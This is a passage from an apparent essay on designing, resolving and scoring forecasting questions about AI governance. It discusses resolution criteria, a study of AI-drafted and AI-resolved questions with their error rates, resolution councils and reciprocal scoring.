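The forecaster therefore wrote a question about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors. The question would resolve as yes if three conditions were met by the end of 2025. The trust had to have appointed every director it was allowed to. Two directors had to have technical expertise in AI safety or security, with at least one of them in safety. And there had to be no credible reports that employees didn't know when the board could and should fire the chief executive over safety.

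Anyone can check how many directors the trust has appointed, and this is reasonable evidence of whether it uses its power. The part about employees is much worse. It could count in Anthropic's favour only because no journalist had looked into it, and it doesn't say how many employees have to be uninformed. An answer of no could also mean either that the trust had left a seat empty or that one employee had complained to a newspaper, so the two parts should be separate questions.

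Criteria can be precise and still impossible to check. In a question about compulsory tests by independent auditors, the same forecaster required that the auditors' key staff not have been friends with important employees of the AI company for more than a year, but no resolution source records friendships.

### Questions written by AI

Writing questions like these takes time, but Bosse and colleagues showed in 2026 that AI models can do much of the work. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other AI agents then graded each draft on quality, clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only drafts with top marks on all three passed, and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

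Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these questions, rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and considered another 25 trivial or uninteresting. From the expert's check of 100 resolved questions, the researchers estimate that about 3.9% could not be properly resolved, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. The second figure may be lower partly by chance, but an ambiguous phrase also causes trouble only when it is unclear whether the phrase covers what happened. If Congress passes nothing that year, for example, a question can be resolved without deciding exactly what counts as a "safety standard".

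AI agents also resolved the questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro answered each one, and Claude Opus 4.5 also answered the 131 on which they disagreed. The expert found four errors in the sample of 100: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have cancelled. The researchers put the error rate at 4.9%. If errors are independent, a list of five questions would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error. A person needed 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully, so it is practical to have someone check every answer on a short list.

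These rates may be too optimistic for AI governance. The system's questions covered less than three months, while Barnett's covers more than eleven years. That gives agencies, sources and the meanings of words far more time to change. But newer models should make fewer mistakes than those of 2025.

The study also provides some evidence that splitting up a hard question helps. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 after another model researched and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each one. The improvement is small, and chance or the extra research could explain part of it.

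### Strict rules or the spirit of the question

Unforeseen cases can still arise however carefully someone writes the criteria. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a blog post on resolving forecasts, compares the problem to accounting. It describes American accounting as a system of detailed rules and international accounting as relying more on general principles, such as honesty and consistency. Detailed rules make the result predictable and are useful when people don't trust the accountant, but clever companies look for loopholes. Principles are harder to evade but leave more to judgement.

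Forecasters usually prefer strict rules for settling a question, so they know exactly what they are predicting. Readers care more about whether the answer tells them what they wanted to know. For example, a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a forecast of how quickly governments would introduce tests. The post suggests that "the best published estimate" may be a better source than a single named dataset, which could be discontinued, although someone may then have to decide which estimate is best.

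In the discussion that followed, the post's author proposed a compromise in which the question's intent should decide only when the wording is ambiguous. A critic replied that people disagree about which wordings are clear, and that flexible resolution is hard to manage beyond a small group of like-minded people. The critic had become less comfortable using the prediction market Polymarket after it changed, in the critic's view, the criteria of a question about an American election.

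Optimists and pessimists about AI governance think differently, so their questions should rely mainly on strict rules and use intent only to fill gaps. The RAND Forecasting Initiative does this. It gives detailed lists, then leaves unforeseen cases to its staff, who must follow the spirit of "substantive regulation". The Manifold question about regulating AI development by the end of 2025 depended much more on intent. It required measures meant to stop companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities, and flawed rules could count if their goal was to reduce AI risk. It was easy to resolve as no because no federal measure that year came close to qualifying.

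### Resolution councils

A *resolution council* is a panel of experts who decide questions that no document can settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long 2023 list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, relies heavily on one. It sorts its most important questions into those suitable for forecasting tournaments, those that need research or new data, and those that may be impossible to resolve. According to the list, the line between tournament questions and unresolvable ones is "fairly arbitrary", and a willing council could make many of the unresolvable ones suitable for tournaments.

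For instance, one question is when AI will reach 95% on a test of resistance to misleading inputs. It resolves when someone builds a model that could reach that score, even if nobody submits it to the official leaderboard. If the leaderboard closes, the council gives its best guess. Another question includes a technical term that is under-defined on purpose, and the council interprets it.

Councils can also judge some counterfactuals. Some researchers set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council for this purpose, and used the board game Othello as an example. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at Othello just by playing against itself. If nobody had bothered to build the program by then, experts could still judge whether the technology of 2020 would have been good enough.

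But experts can't supply facts that nobody has. One question on the 2023 list is how much extinction risk would come from the first model trained with ten times as much computing power as GPT-4. According to the list, a council wouldn't necessarily know more about this than the forecasters.

In AI governance, a council would be most useful for judging the part of a claim that precise questions leave out. Barnett and a pessimist could each choose two experts, and the four would choose a fifth. In January 2030 the council would vote on whether US regulation of frontier AI had become stricter since January 2027. The two sides should name the members and their replacements now, and publish every vote. If the council split three to two, readers would know that the word "stricter" was still too vague to apply clearly to the facts.

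### What precise questions lose

*Systematizing Epistemics* gives an example of how a precise question can fail to test the claim it replaces. A pundit predicts more Chinese aggression, and a question writer asks instead whether anyone will die in a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea. The new question is easy to resolve, but a deadly clash between Vietnam and the Philippines would count as a yes, while a bloodless Chinese blockade would not.

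The five questions about Barnett's claim have the same weakness. If the Trump administration's voluntary vetting already works much like licensing, officials could keep tightening it until 2029 without any of the questions resolving yes. Several could also resolve yes if Congress passed a weak law with a large exemption.

A badly chosen threshold makes a question less informative. One option on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* is a law that sorts AI applications into at least two risk categories with different rules for each. Traders gave it a 66% chance. Almost any AI bill that treats some systems as more dangerous than others would satisfy it, so readers would learn little from a yes about how broad the law was.

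The scorer should therefore publish the original sentence and the council's verdict next to the questions. If the precise questions resolve in Barnett's favour but the council finds that regulation hasn't become stricter, the questions were probably poor indicators, and readers should trust the total less.

### Predicting other people's judgments

For some claims, neither documents nor a council can provide an answer soon enough, or at all. For these, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose *intersubjective* measures, which score people on how well they predict one another's judgments. In their preferred version, *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2050 or about what a policy would do if a government adopted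 it immediately.

A team that has to predict its rivals' forecasts, and can't communicate with them but knows they are careful and well informed, has good reason to work out the right answer and expect them to do the same. Karger and colleagues report that in an earlier study, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as direct forecasts of the events. The method fails if the teams collude or settle on an obvious number such as 50%, so the organisers have to make both hard.

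They would also use forecasters' judgments to choose indicator questions before any of them resolve. For a possible indicator A and a long-term outcome X, they calculate an *evidence ratio*:

evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread)

The numerator is how far the answer to A would move the average forecast of X. The spread is the standard deviation of the forecasts in each case, and ε prevents division by zero. In one of the paper's examples, forecasters give a 45% chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 if AI passes a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. If the spread is 10 percentage points, the ratio is about 3.5. If the indicator is instead whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, the growth forecast is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

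The weakness of all these measures is that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. If two teams in early 2023 had both put the chance of a federal rule on frontier AI by the end of the year at 5%, they would have predicted each other perfectly, and Biden's order would have proved both badly wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share a misconception. They consider this risk greater when teams judge policies, because no later event can expose the mistake. The evidence ratio has the same limit, since it measures how much forecasters *think* an indicator matters.

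Metaculus has tried a simple, related method on AI governance. *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) was about the site's forecast of whether the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. It opened on 18 August and resolved as no eleven days later. Forecasters got their scores more than three years before the deadline for the law, but those scores only measure how well they predicted other forecasters' views.

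Karger and colleagues would treat intersubjective scores with caution until they had compared them with real outcomes. They suggest pairing each question about an event with one about the other team's forecast. Teams could do this with the five questions about Barnett's claim. If the people who best predicted the other team's forecasts also have the best Brier scores in 2030, their judgments about how 2023 would have gone without the safety community will deserve more attention, though still less than a forecast that events can prove wrong.
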